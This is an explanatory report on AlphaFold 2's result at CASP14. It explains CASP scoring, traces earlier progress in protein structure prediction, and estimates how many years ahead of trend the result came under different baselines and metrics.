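# AlphaFold 2 at CASP14: how large the leap was, why one laboratory made it, and how fast others caught up

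## What is CASP, and how does it score a predicted protein structure?

AlphaFold 2 is a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, entered it in the fourteenth Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP14) in 2020. CASP is a blind test of prediction methods that has run every two years since 1994, most recently as CASP17 in 2026. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published, research groups send in predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 with a leap in accuracy that *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes as unparalleled in the contest's history.

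### Proteins and the slow work of measuring them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of which living things use 20 common kinds. An amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the chain's backbone and carries a side chain that differs from kind to kind. Each residue has a carbon atom called the alpha carbon in the middle of its stretch of backbone, and CASP's main score tracks only these atoms. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which they need in order to work. In this field, a "structure" is a list of coordinates for the atoms of the folded chain, measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

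Laboratories can read a protein's sequence from its gene quickly and in bulk, but measuring its structure takes far longer. In X-ray crystallography, researchers must first crystallise the protein, then work out the positions of its atoms from the pattern of scattered X-rays. Cryo-electron microscopy produces images of frozen molecules, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) yields distances between atoms from their magnetic signals. Of the 52 structures that reached the CASP14 assessors in time, 42 came from crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and three from NMR, according to the organisers' overview of the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

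Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own paper on the system, that solving a single structure by experiment takes months to years. By then, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of protein sequences were known. Some structures take much longer. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that their group had X-ray data on one receptor for almost a decade without managing to solve its structure.

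### Predicting the shape and explaining the folding

Prediction is possible in principle because, with some exceptions, a protein's sequence determines its shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed this in 1961 with an experiment in which an unfolded protein refolded by itself. Bouatta and colleagues distinguish three problems that the phrase "protein folding problem" has come to cover. The first is the physics of which forces act on the chain and what motions bring it to its final shape. The second is a puzzle that Cyrus Levinthal raised in 1968. A chain of 100 residues that tried out shapes at random would need about 10^52 years to find the right one, yet most proteins with a single compact unit fold within milliseconds to seconds. The third is structure prediction, the practical task of computing the final shape from the sequence with the help of any available data. In their view,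 a method that does this well resembles a powerful new laboratory technique and does not by itself explain how proteins fold.

This is why some scientists objected when CASP's organisers spoke of a solution in 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a real protein folds without using its relatives' sequences, whereas the programs rely on them. The second is that a solution should include the folding process. They reply to the second that Levinthal's puzzle does not require a special pathway, because the chain's energy falls progressively as it folds, which is enough to guide it. Laboratories have also designed many proteins that fold, although nobody designed a pathway for them. Lupas and colleagues dismiss such objections as semantics, but they acknowledge that a static structure leaves out things such as how the protein reaches it, how the protein later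 moves and what it binds to. The dispute over the word "solved" does not affect the scores, because CASP compares only final structures.

### Templates, alignments and coevolution

A purely physical calculation would simulate the forces between atoms until the protein chain settled into a stable shape. According to Bouatta and colleagues, such simulations have folded only small proteins, of 10 to 80 residues. Predictors have therefore relied on two kinds of evolutionary information.

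A template is a known structure of a related protein. Related proteins keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged so far that the relationship is hard to detect. A predictor can search the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, for a relative of the target, align the two sequences, and use the relative's backbone as a starting model. Each step introduces errors. In the first CASP, predictors struggled to produce a model closer to the measured structure than the nearest template was.

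The other source is the multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one related protein per row and one position of the chain per column. It can be built from sequences alone. Suppose a bulky residue at position 12 presses against a small one at position 87. If a mutation makes the first smaller, a mutation that makes the second larger can fill the gap, so across many species the two columns will tend to change together. This pattern, called coevolution, suggests that the two positions touch in the folded protein even though they are 75 places apart on the chain, and the fold can be worked out from enough such pairs.

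Two positions can vary together without touching. If position 12 touches 87 and 87 touches 140, columns 12 and 140 may also vary together, so a method has to weigh all pairs at once to separate direct links from indirect ones. The statistical methods used before deep learning also needed at least several hundred sequences to detect a pattern, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the overview of CASP13. A protein with few known relatives was therefore hard to predict, since it had no template to copy and few sequences to align.

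### How a round runs

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid advances in protein structure prediction that did not carry over to real use. Lupas and colleagues write that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up the first round of CASP in 1994 to rule this out.

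CASP14 followed a typical timetable, except that the pandemic delayed its start. The organisers asked laboratories for proteins whose structures they expected to make public by mid-September 2020, and 39 experimental groups in 15 countries supplied targets. The organisers released the sequences from 18 May to 31 July. Automatic servers, which run without human involvement, had 72 hours to return a structure, while other groups normally had three weeks. The CASP7 overview, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, explains that the organisers moved to a three-week window in that round to lose fewer targets to leaks of experimental results.

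A group may submit up to five models per target and marks one as its first choice. CASP counted 43,217 models of single protein chains in 2020. Not all were independent, because the organisers publish the servers' models shortly after the servers' deadline, and other groups may use them. On one CASP14 target, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted coordinates from the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their first choice.

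The test is blind on both sides. Predictors cannot see the measured structures, and assessors know each group only by a number (AlphaFold 2 was group 427). CASP's rules bar assessors from competing in the part of the contest they assess, and bar predictors from contacting assessors directly. CASP presents the results at a conference, which in 2020 ran from 30 November to 4 December, and the assessors then publish their analyses.

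Before scoring, the assessors decide which parts of each protein to score as one unit. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold on their own and may swing relative to one another. A model can have every domain right and still score poorly as a whole if one domain sits at the wrong angle. So the assessors split some targets into evaluation units, mainly where the submitted models fit the parts clearly better than the whole, or where relatives of the protein exist in more than one arrangement. Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues defined 96 units for CASP14, as they report in *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment* (2021). Whether a target is split affects its scores. The best model of one viral protein, which they kept as a single unit, scored 77.1 out of 100, while the best scores on two portions taken separately were 88.0 and 89.6.

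Each unit then goes into a difficulty class.

| Class | Relation to structures already known | Units in CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy (template-based modelling) | A good template is easy to find | 27 |
| TBM-hard | Templates exist but are harder to find or use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
| FM (free modelling) | No detectable relative of known structure | 23 |

The classes depend partly on how good that year's programs were, because Kinch and colleagues combined each unit's similarity to its best template with the average score of the 20 best servers on that unit. They note that better servers made the CASP14 targets harder to classify. To compare rounds, the organisers plot accuracy against a separate difficulty scale based only on similarity to known structures. Bouatta and colleagues point out that CASP targets are usually harder to predict than a recent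 structure picked at random from the Protein Data Bank.

### GDT_TS and RMSD

CASP's main accuracy score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and finds the distance between the two positions of each alpha carbon. It then works out what percentage of residues lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of where they should be. The score, as defined in CASP's *Results Table HELP*, is the plain average of the four percentages:

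GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a protein has 100 residues, and 60 of them fall within 1 Å, 80 within 2 Å, 90 within 4 Å and 96 within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 96) / 4 = 81.5. The counts are cumulative, so a residue within 1 Å gets full credit, one between 1 and 2 Å gets three quarters, one between 2 and 4 Å gets half, and one between 4 and 8 Å gets a quarter. The four residues more than 8 Å away get no credit, whether they are off by 9 Å or 50 Å.

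A more or less random model scores about 20. At about 50, the overall fold is right, meaning that the chain follows roughly the correct path through space, but the details are unreliable. Published rules of thumb differ on a score of 70. Lupas and colleagues take it to mean that the local path of the chain is also accurate, while Bouatta and colleagues take it to mean only that the overall fold is correct. As scores rise above 80, more and more of the details are right.

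CASP's organisers begin to call a model competitive with experiment at a score of 90. They do not expect 100, because measured structures contain errors of their own. In earlier rounds, the trend lines for the best models levelled off at about 90 even on the easiest targets, so the threshold is inferred from past results and not from a direct measurement of experimental error. Bouatta and colleagues set the threshold for experimental accuracy at 95. Lupas and colleagues also give 95 as a rough guide, yet they place AlphaFold 2's median score of 92.4 in the range of experimental structures. The number of targets that count as "solved" therefore depends on the threshold used.

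Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is the older measure, and lower is better. It is the square root of the average squared distance across residues, so large misses count heavily. If a model has 90 residues off by 1 Å and a loose tail of ten residues off by 20 Å, its RMSD is 6.4 Å. A second model with all 100 residues off by 6.4 Å has the same RMSD, but its details are useless, whereas the first model is nearly right. For the same distances, GDT_TS is 90 for the first model and 25 for the second.

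RMSD works well when models are good throughout, and it has the advantage of being a length. Kryshtafovych and colleagues equate a GDT_TS of 90 with an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 with about 2.5 Å. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. DeepMind's paper uses a variant of RMSD that covers 95% of the residues, so a misplaced tail doesn't dominate the result.

A model with every residue off by 0.9 Å gets a GDT_TS of 100, the same as a perfect copy. CASP therefore also computes GDT_HA, a high-accuracy version with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, on which that model would get 75.

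### The summed z-score

CASP ranks groups using z-scores. A z-score is a group's score on a target minus the average score of all entries, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the entries' scores vary. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, CASP then drops every model more than two standard deviations below the average and recalculates the z-scores, so that a few very poor entries don't distort the scale. It raises any z-score below a floor, set at either −2 or 0, to that floor, and adds up each group's z-scores over all targets.

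The choice of floor can greatly change the total for a group that skips targets, because a missing model counts as −2 under one version and 0 under the other. The group FOLDYNE, which entered a single domain in CASP14, has a total of −181.3 when missing models count as −2 and 0.7 when they count as 0. The choice makes little difference to the leaders, who predicted everything and seldom did badly.

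A z-score measures the distance from rivals. It contains no information about absolute accuracy, as an invented contest among five groups shows:

| Target | GDT_TS of the five groups | Average | Standard deviation | Winner's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| B | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 90 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| C | 50, 55, 60, 65, 92 | 64.4 | 14.7 | 1.88 |

The winners on targets A and B both get a z-score of 1.41, although the winning model on A is a rough fold and the one on B is as good as an experimental structure. The winning models on B and C are equally accurate, and the z-score is higher on C only because the other four groups did worse. AlphaFold 2's total of 244.0 in CASP14, an average of 2.65 over 92 domains, likewise depends on how well the other groups did in 2020. Totals from different rounds are not comparable, because a group whose models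 stayed equally accurate from one round to the next would get lower z-scores if everyone else improved.

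## How fast was prediction improving before 2020?

Z-scores are not comparable between rounds, so progress before AlphaFold 2 has to be measured by GDT_TS and by counts of correctly placed residues. On the hardest targets, accuracy rose slowly from almost nothing between 1994 and 2000, then barely changed for about a decade. It improved slightly in 2014 and rose steeply in 2016 and in 2018, when DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold 1.

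### Why rounds are hard to compare

Every round uses new proteins, so a higher average score may mean better methods or easier targets. *Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments* (Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues, 2003) ranked the targets of the first five rounds by how much of each protein's structure matched the closest known structure, and by what share of the matching residues were identical. The average of the two ranks served as a difficulty scale. This scale works for proteins with a usable template. For a protein with a new fold, difficulty depends on other things, such as its size and whether the chain forms mostly helices, which early predictors handled best, or mostly flat sheets, which they handled worst.

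The evaluation units also tend to become larger and more complex as predictors improve, because assessors split a protein partly according to how well the submitted models fit it as a whole. According to *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13*, this can hide part of the progress. The proteins themselves have tended to be much larger since CASP11.

Comparing CASP rounds became harder still once predictors began to rely on coevolution, because their results then depended on how many related sequences each target had, which the difficulty scale does not count. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in CASP13, notes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that most free modelling targets in CASP11 had few related sequences. This blog post, written just after the conference, is the most cited attempt to quantify the pace of progress. CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13 can be compared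 more reliably than most rounds, since Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in the average difficulty of their free modelling targets. But that check is also based on similarity to known structures and does not account for the number of related sequences.

### Slow gains, then a flat decade

Lupas and colleagues write that predictions in CASP1 were essentially random for targets without a template. After CASP2, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

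Venclovas and colleagues tracked progress on new-fold targets by counting how many residues of a model lay within 8 Å of their measured positions. This is a loose standard, but a fragment that meets it usually looks right. They took 60 such residues, averaged over the six best models for each target, as a convenient threshold for a good model. Only one target passed the threshold in CASP3, compared with six of 14 in CASP4 and all but three of those longer than 60 residues in CASP5. The single best model per target showed no clear gain from CASP4 to CASP5, so the best groups seem to have stopped improving while others caught up. But CASP5 had only 15 new-fold targets, so a modest advance could have gone unnoticed.

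Most of the gains in those years came on targets of medium difficulty. Better search tools found increasingly distant relatives of a protein, which gave predictors more templates to copy. But as of 2002, Venclovas and colleagues found no effective way to make a model better than a correct copy of its template.

AlQuraishi averaged the leading groups' scores on free modelling targets, the hard ones, and describes their accuracy as basically flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012. Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from CASP5 to CASP12, based on the organisers' chart, which fits one curve per round through the best model for every target, including the easy ones. There was still some progress in these years. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* lists among the highlights of CASP7, in 2006, models that improved on the best single template and automatic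 servers that were catching up with human experts. These advances did little for proteins with no template.

### Contact prediction

Progress came from predicting which residues touch. Researchers had tried since the 1990s to do this from coevolution, with poor results. CASP counts two residues as in contact if their beta carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains, lie less than 8 Å apart. The organisers' headline measure is precision, the share of predicted contacts that are real. For a protein of L residues, they calculate it from the L/5 contacts that a group is most confident about, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart on the chain. A chain of 150 residues therefore gives 30 contacts. For many years precision was typically 20% or slightly more, which means about six of the 30 were real, too few to determine a fold.

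The main obstacle was telling direct links from indirect ones. AlQuraishi (2019) reports in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, the journal version of the blog post, that researchers had worked out the basis of a remedy by 1999 but could test it only in simulation because the available families of sequences were too small. From around 2010, once sequencing had produced enough data, several groups made the method work on real proteins, using an approach known as direct coupling analysis.

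Coupling methods were slow to reach CASP. The newest ones did not take part in CASP10, probably because none of its 114 targets had a deep enough alignment, according to *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10*. In CASP11, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used predicted contacts to model one protein accurately without a template, but the average precision of contact predictions rose only a little. In CASP12 it jumped to 47%, or about 14 real contacts out of every 30 predicted. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this one of the biggest single improvements in any CASP measure.

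Accounts differ on how much of the 2016 jump came from statistics and how much from neural networks. Kryshtafovych and colleagues give most of the credit to the proper treatment of indirect links, helped by fairly conventional machine learning. AlQuraishi gives more credit to convolutional networks, a type of neural network developed for images, and above all to the group of Jinbo Xu, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The two accounts can be reconciled because Xu's network already improved contact prediction in CASP12, but his group had not finished connecting it to a program that builds structures. The group that led in structures that year made little use of deep learning.

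Xu treated the table of all residue pairs as a picture. A protein of 150 residues gives a grid of 150 by 150 cells, and each cell holds the evidence that one pair is in contact. Coupling statistics produce a blurred and speckled version of this picture. The network trains on proteins of known structure to predict the true contact map from the alignment and coupling data, and so learns what real contact maps look like. Two neighbouring strands of a sheet, for example, appear as a diagonal line of contacts, so a gap in such a line is probably a missed contact and an isolated speck is probably noise. Earlier methods made little use of the rest of the picture when scoring each cell, whereas a deep network can use all of it.

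In CASP13, when several groups used networks of this kind, the best precision reached 70%, meaning that 70% of the contacts a group predicted most confidently were real. On ten of the 31 free modelling targets, every contact in the scored set was real. The networks also handled thin alignments better. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (2019) reports performance of around 24% on a harsher test, which takes as many predicted contacts as the protein has residues and also penalises a group for the real contacts it misses.

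Better contact predictions led to more accurate structures. According to Lupas and colleagues, the best models for hard targets had a GDT_TS of around 40 before CASP13 and over 60 at CASP13.

| Round | Best predictions for the hardest targets | Precision of the best contact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) | Essentially random | – |
| CASP2 to CASP4 (1996–2000) | Steady gains from a very low base | – |
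| CASP5 (2002) | No clear gain | Low |
| CASP6 to CASP10 (2004–2012) | Nearly flat | About 20% |
| CASP11 (2014) | Slight gain | Slightly higher |
| CASP12 (2016) | Clear gain, to a GDT_TS of around 40 | 47% |
| CASP13 (2018) | GDT_TS above 60 | 70% |

In CASP13, every free modelling target with a deep alignment (at least as many effectively different sequences as the protein had residues) received a model scoring above 50, which means the overall fold was correct. In 2019, a year before AlphaFold 2, Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the new methods had essentially solved fold prediction for single chains, given enough sequences.

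### From contacts to distances

A contact is a yes-or-no fact. It does not distinguish a pair 9 Å apart from one 40 Å apart, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone building a model. A few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, Xu posted a paper on a version of the group's program, RaptorX, that predicted distances instead. For each pair of residues, it divided the possible distances into narrow ranges and gave each range a probability, such as 10% for 4 to 4.5 Å. From the mean and spread of these probabilities it calculated an upper and a lower bound for the distance, and it passed the bounds to an existing program that looked for a shape to satisfy them. (AlQuraishi's blog post describes Xu's program as keeping only the likeliest distance; the journal version corrects this.)

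Some competitors expected Xu to win CASP13. DeepMind had arrived at distance prediction too, apparently independently, and made fuller use of the probabilities.

### How AlphaFold 1 worked

Like its rivals, AlphaFold 1 began by collecting related sequences, aligning them and extracting coevolution signals. A convolutional network then predicted the probability that each pair of residues lay within each range of distances. The network was hundreds of layers deep, far deeper than earlier ones in the field. It used dilated convolutions, filters that sample widely spaced cells in the grid of residue pairs, to relate distant parts of the chain.

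The next step was the new one. AlphaFold 1 turned the probabilities into a potential, a function that gives any proposed shape of the chain an energy, with low energy for shapes that fit the predictions. In simplified form:

E = −Σ ln [ P(d) / R(d) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of residues. For each pair, d is the distance in the proposed shape, P(d) is the probability the network gave to that distance, and R(d) is the probability of that distance for residue pairs in general. R, which AlQuraishi calls the reference state, stops the potential from favouring a distance merely because it is common in all proteins.

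Suppose that for one pair of residues the network assigns a 60% probability to a distance of about 7 Å and 2% to about 15 Å, while the general frequencies of those distances are 5% and 10%. At 7 Å the pair contributes −ln(0.60/0.05), or about −2.5, to the energy. At 15 Å it contributes −ln(0.02/0.10), or about +1.6. Moving the residues from 15 Å apart to 7 Å apart therefore lowers the energy by about 4.1, unless the move puts other pairs at less favorable distances.

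AlphaFold 1 then smoothed these values into continuous curves and added conventional physical terms from Rosetta, the modelling software of Baker's laboratory. The resulting function had a slope at every point, so a computer could calculate which small change to the protein's shape lowered the energy fastest, make that change, and repeat until no small change lowered it further. This procedure, called gradient descent, can easily get stuck on a rugged energy surface, so most groups relied on elaborate searches through many candidate shapes. AlphaFold 1's surface for each protein was smooth enough that gradient descent alone usually led close to the right fold.

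*Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks in the 13th critical assessment*, DeepMind's own account, describes three systems, all guided by predicted distances. Two assembled structures from short fragments generated by another network, and only the third relied on gradient descent. According to AlQuraishi, the team discovered halfway through the contest that gradient descent, the simpler method, was good enough. He also finds precedents for most of the method's parts, including potentials specific to one protein, but considers the learned reference state an innovation.

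### What AlphaFold 1 was worth

AlphaFold 1 came first in free modelling, but Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan won the template-based category, and AlphaFold 1 had the best model on only about a third of all targets. Zhang's group still used yes-or-no contacts, but it combined them with templates and a much more sophisticated program for folding the chain.

In a blog post, AlQuraishi estimated the expected gain for CASP13 from the average gain per round in the leading group's mean GDT_TS between CASP10 and CASP12. AlphaFold 1 advanced by about 1.8 times that amount, and Zhang's group, in second place, advanced by almost exactly that amount. By this measure, the field was keeping its recent pace without DeepMind, and DeepMind added most of another round's expected gain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that other groups passed AlphaFold 1's level in CASP14.

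The estimate depends heavily on the years chosen for the baseline, and AlQuraishi advises treating it with great caution. The baseline covers just two intervals, one with hardly any progress and one with a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best average rose by 1 point in CASP11 and 9 points in CASP12. An ordinary round is then worth 5 points, and 1.8 rounds are worth 9 points, no more than the gain in 2016. AlQuraishi judges the CASP12 advance to have been about as large as AlphaFold 1's in absolute terms, though it made few headlines. Measured against the flat decade before CASP10, either advance would be worth a great many rounds. Because the field moves in bursts, "years of progress" is an unreliable unit, including for estimates of AlphaFold 2's advance.

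AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas that others could copy and half from sophisticated engineering of the network. A combination of Xu's predicted distances and Zhang's folding program might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, but the two groups worked separately and largely in secret. AlQuraishi blames this secrecy partly on CASP's central place in the field, because groups guard their discoveries for two years at a time until the results are out.

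### What forecasters expected next

In December 2018, AlQuraishi made the most specific forecast on record before CASP14. If the trend including AlphaFold 1 continued, the mean GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more rounds, by 2022, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then be called solved. AlQuraishi saw no real reason to assume that the trend would hold without new ideas, and warned that people had perhaps left the conference too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. In the 2019 version, AlQuraishi extended the timeline to about five years and argued more strongly that progress would continue, because the rapid growth in known sequences would bring improvements even without better methods.

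AlQuraishi expected fine detail to take about ten years, with most targets scoring above 90 by the late 2020s. This forecast deserves less weight because AlQuraishi first published it after the event, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). In the same post, AlQuraishi recalled expecting a median error of 4 Å by 2022 (RMSD over the alpha carbons), and described the four-year forecast more loosely than in the original, as a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90. Still, AlQuraishi already thought fine detail was far off in the 2018 post, writing that drug design needs an accuracy of about 1 Å around the site where a drug binds, and that it was unclear whether the field had made any detectable progress towards this.

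A similar expectation led CASP's organisers to add a category for refining rough models in 2008. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues' CASP14 overview, they reasoned that methods based on patterns in data would hit a ceiling, and that atomic accuracy would require physics and a search through nearby shapes. AlQuraishi likewise recalls thinking that an error as low as 1.6 Å might be out of reach without simulating the forces between atoms.

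The forecasting site Metaculus asked the public whether there would be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031. From early 2019, its forecasters put the chance above 80%, but this covered twelve years and so gives little indication of when they expected the breakthrough. If the chance were the same in every two-year period, 80% over the whole window would correspond to about 24% for any single round of CASP. The question's criteria were also strict enough that AlphaFold 2's result in CASP14 did not technically meet them. A figure of 99% for the same question, which appears beside Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), dates from after CASP14, so it is not a forecast of that round.

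## How far above that trend did AlphaFold 2 land?

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS in CASP14 was 92.4, above the threshold of 90 that CASP's organisers use for calling a model competitive with experiment. On the hardest targets, the best models' scores rose from a little over 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. The 2020 score was about 13 years ahead of the average pace since 1994, but only half a year ahead of the pace from 2016 to 2018. The jump looks larger on measures that give more weight to fine detail.

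### The scores

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for 92 domains. Taking the best of its five models for each domain, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 domains and above 70 on 87. Counting only its first-choice models lowers the average score only slightly, from 88.8 to 88.0. According to AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, half of the structures had an RMSD below 1.6 Å over the alpha carbons, and three quarters were below 2.5 Å. Over all atoms, including the side chains, the figures rise to 2.1 Å and 3 Å.

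Most of the gain came on hard targets. Easy ones had little room for improvement, because the best models in earlier rounds already scored close to 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues plot the best model's score for each target against the target's difficulty. The CASP14 trend line falls only from about 95 at the easy end to about 85 at the hard end, where the 2018 line was just above 60. Even among free modelling targets, about 30% received a model above 90, and 75% received one of at least 80. These percentages count the best model from any group, but AlphaFold 2 supplied nearly all of those models. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives AlphaFold 2's own median on free modelling targets as 87.0.

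Groups had produced very accurate models of a few hard targets before 2020. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro list 12 hard units from 2018 on which many groups came close to atomic accuracy. The best model of one 77-residue unit on that list scored 91. In 2020 such accuracy became routine and extended to larger proteins.

Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues point out in *3D assessment* that other groups in CASP14 often got the overall path of the chain right, and that AlphaFold 2's advantage lay largely in the details. On one domain of a viral RNA polymerase, for example, AlphaFold 2 scored 78.8 and a server from Zhang's group scored 70.8. But AlQuraishi describes other targets on which AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 and the next best method scored 20, no better than a random model.

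AlphaFold 2's summed z-score was 244.0. Jumper and colleagues give 90.8 for the runner-up, Baker's group, while Edmunds, Alharbi and colleagues (2023) give 92.1 in *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server*. The figures probably differ because CASP uses two floors, and a floor of 0 removes a group's few negative scores, which raises its total slightly. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* puts AlphaFold 2's score at two to three times the runner-up's, depending on the class of target.

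Sources also give different, though probably compatible, counts of how often AlphaFold 2 had the best model. Just after the conference, AlQuraishi counted 88 of 97 targets, whereas the CASP overview reports that another group scored higher on only four. The counts can both be right because AlphaFold 2 did not have a score for all of the 96 or 97 units in these totals. Jumper and colleagues analyse 92 domains, and if other groups did better on four of those, AlphaFold 2 was best on the other 88. In 2018, AlphaFold 1 was best on about a third of the targets.

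### Turning the jump into years

AI Impacts is a research group that collects sudden jumps in past technologies as evidence on whether AI might advance in the same way. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it came:

years ahead = (observed score − trend score) / points gained per year

The trend score is the last known score plus the progress expected since then. In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, so the trend score is now 610. If a new invention takes the measure to 800, that score is 190 units above trend, or 95 years ahead at the old rate. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years ahead and large if it is at least a hundred.

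For CASP, the calculation requires a series of scores on the hardest targets. Predictions in 1994 were essentially random, which corresponds to a score of about 20. Lupas and colleagues put the best models at around 40 before CASP13 and over 60 in that round. The organisers' chart shows about 85 for 2020. All four figures are rounded readings from charts or rules of thumb, so the results are rough.

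The rate for CASP10 to CASP12 is the least certain input. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* states only that AlphaFold 1's advance was about 1.8 times the average gain per round in that period. The blogger automatic-ally (2018), in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, reads that article's graph as a rise from 40 to about 58 between 2016 and 2018. If that rise of about 18 points was 1.8 times the average gain, the average was about 10 points per round, or five per year.

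| Baseline | Points per year | Trend score for 2020 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record (1994–2018) | (60 − 20) / 24 = 1.67 | 63.3 | (85 − 63.3) / 1.67 = 13 |
| CASP10 to CASP12 (2012–2016) | 5 | 70 | (85 − 70) / 5 = 3 |
| CASP12 to CASP13 (2016–2018) | (60 − 40) / 2 = 10 | 80 | (85 − 80) / 10 = 0.5 |
| AlQuraishi's forecast (2018–2022) | (85 − 60) / 4 = 6.25 | 72.5 | (85 − 72.5) / 6.25 = 2 |

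Only the trend over the whole record puts AlphaFold 2 more than ten years ahead. That trend includes AlphaFold 1's advance in 2018. If it stops at 2016, before DeepMind entered, the rate drops to 0.9 points a year and the lead grows to about 25 years.

The rate of five points a year is probably too high, because it would mean that the leading group averaged about 20 in 2012, which is no better than chance. If the true figure for 2012 was 30, the rate was 2.5 points a year and AlphaFold 2 came eight years early, still short of ten. A gain of 25 points in two years is more than ten years early only if the earlier rate was below about 2.1 points a year. To get a rate that low, the baseline has to include a good part of the flat decade before 2012.

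The lead still depends on which rounds are used to calculate the trend if AlphaFold 2 is given its median of 87 on free modelling targets and AlphaFold 1 is given 58. It is then about 16 years using the whole record, four using CASP10 to CASP12 and one using CASP12 to CASP13.

After one surprising jump, AI Impacts researchers keep the old rate of progress as their baseline, but after two in a row they treat the faster pace as the new trend. CASP arguably had two in a row, in 2016 and 2018. By that rule the recent pace is the right baseline, and AlphaFold 2's gain on GDT_TS amounts to well under ten years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts also calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend, and CASP's progress had been so uneven that it barely formed one.

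AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the list of cases, predates CASP14, as it was last substantially updated in April 2020. It covers 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and 20 of them had at least one jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in the ImageNet image recognition contest drew wide attention to deep learning, jumped less than ten years, measured against only two years of earlier contest results. AlQuraishi considers AlexNet's advance incremental next to AlphaFold 2's, which he likens to reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. Taken literally, that comparison puts AlphaFold 2 eight years ahead.

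### How the choice of metric changes the answer

GDT_TS cannot exceed 100, so the same gain means different things at different levels. Going from 40 to 45 closes a twelfth of the gap to a perfect score, while going from 90 to 95 closes half of it. An alternative is to count how many times the gap halves. AI Impacts did something similar for AlexNet when it also tested the logarithm of the error rate.

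On the hardest targets, the shortfall fell from about 80 points in 1994 to 40 in 2018, halving once in 24 years. By 2020 it was 15, a further 1.4 halvings in two years. At the old pace, that drop would have taken 34 years, so AlphaFold 2 was 32 years ahead of the trend.

| Baseline | Years ahead, in points of GDT_TS | Years ahead, in halvings of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 13 | 32 |
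| CASP10 to CASP12 | 3 | 12 |
| CASP12 to CASP13 | 0.5 | 3 |
| AlQuraishi's forecast | 2 | 2 |

At the CASP10 to CASP12 pace, the lead now also passes the ten-year threshold, but at the 2016 to 2018 pace it still does not. With a more realistic ceiling of 95 instead of 100, the first three leads on this scale grow to about 37, 14 and 3.5 years.

RMSD also gives more weight than GDT_TS to improvements in models that are already accurate. By Kryshtafovych and colleagues' conversion, raising GDT_TS from 80 to 90, an increase of one eighth, corresponds to a 40% fall in RMSD, from about 2.5 Å to 1.5 Å. But RMSD works poorly for the rough models of earlier rounds, so it is hard to build a long baseline in ångströms.

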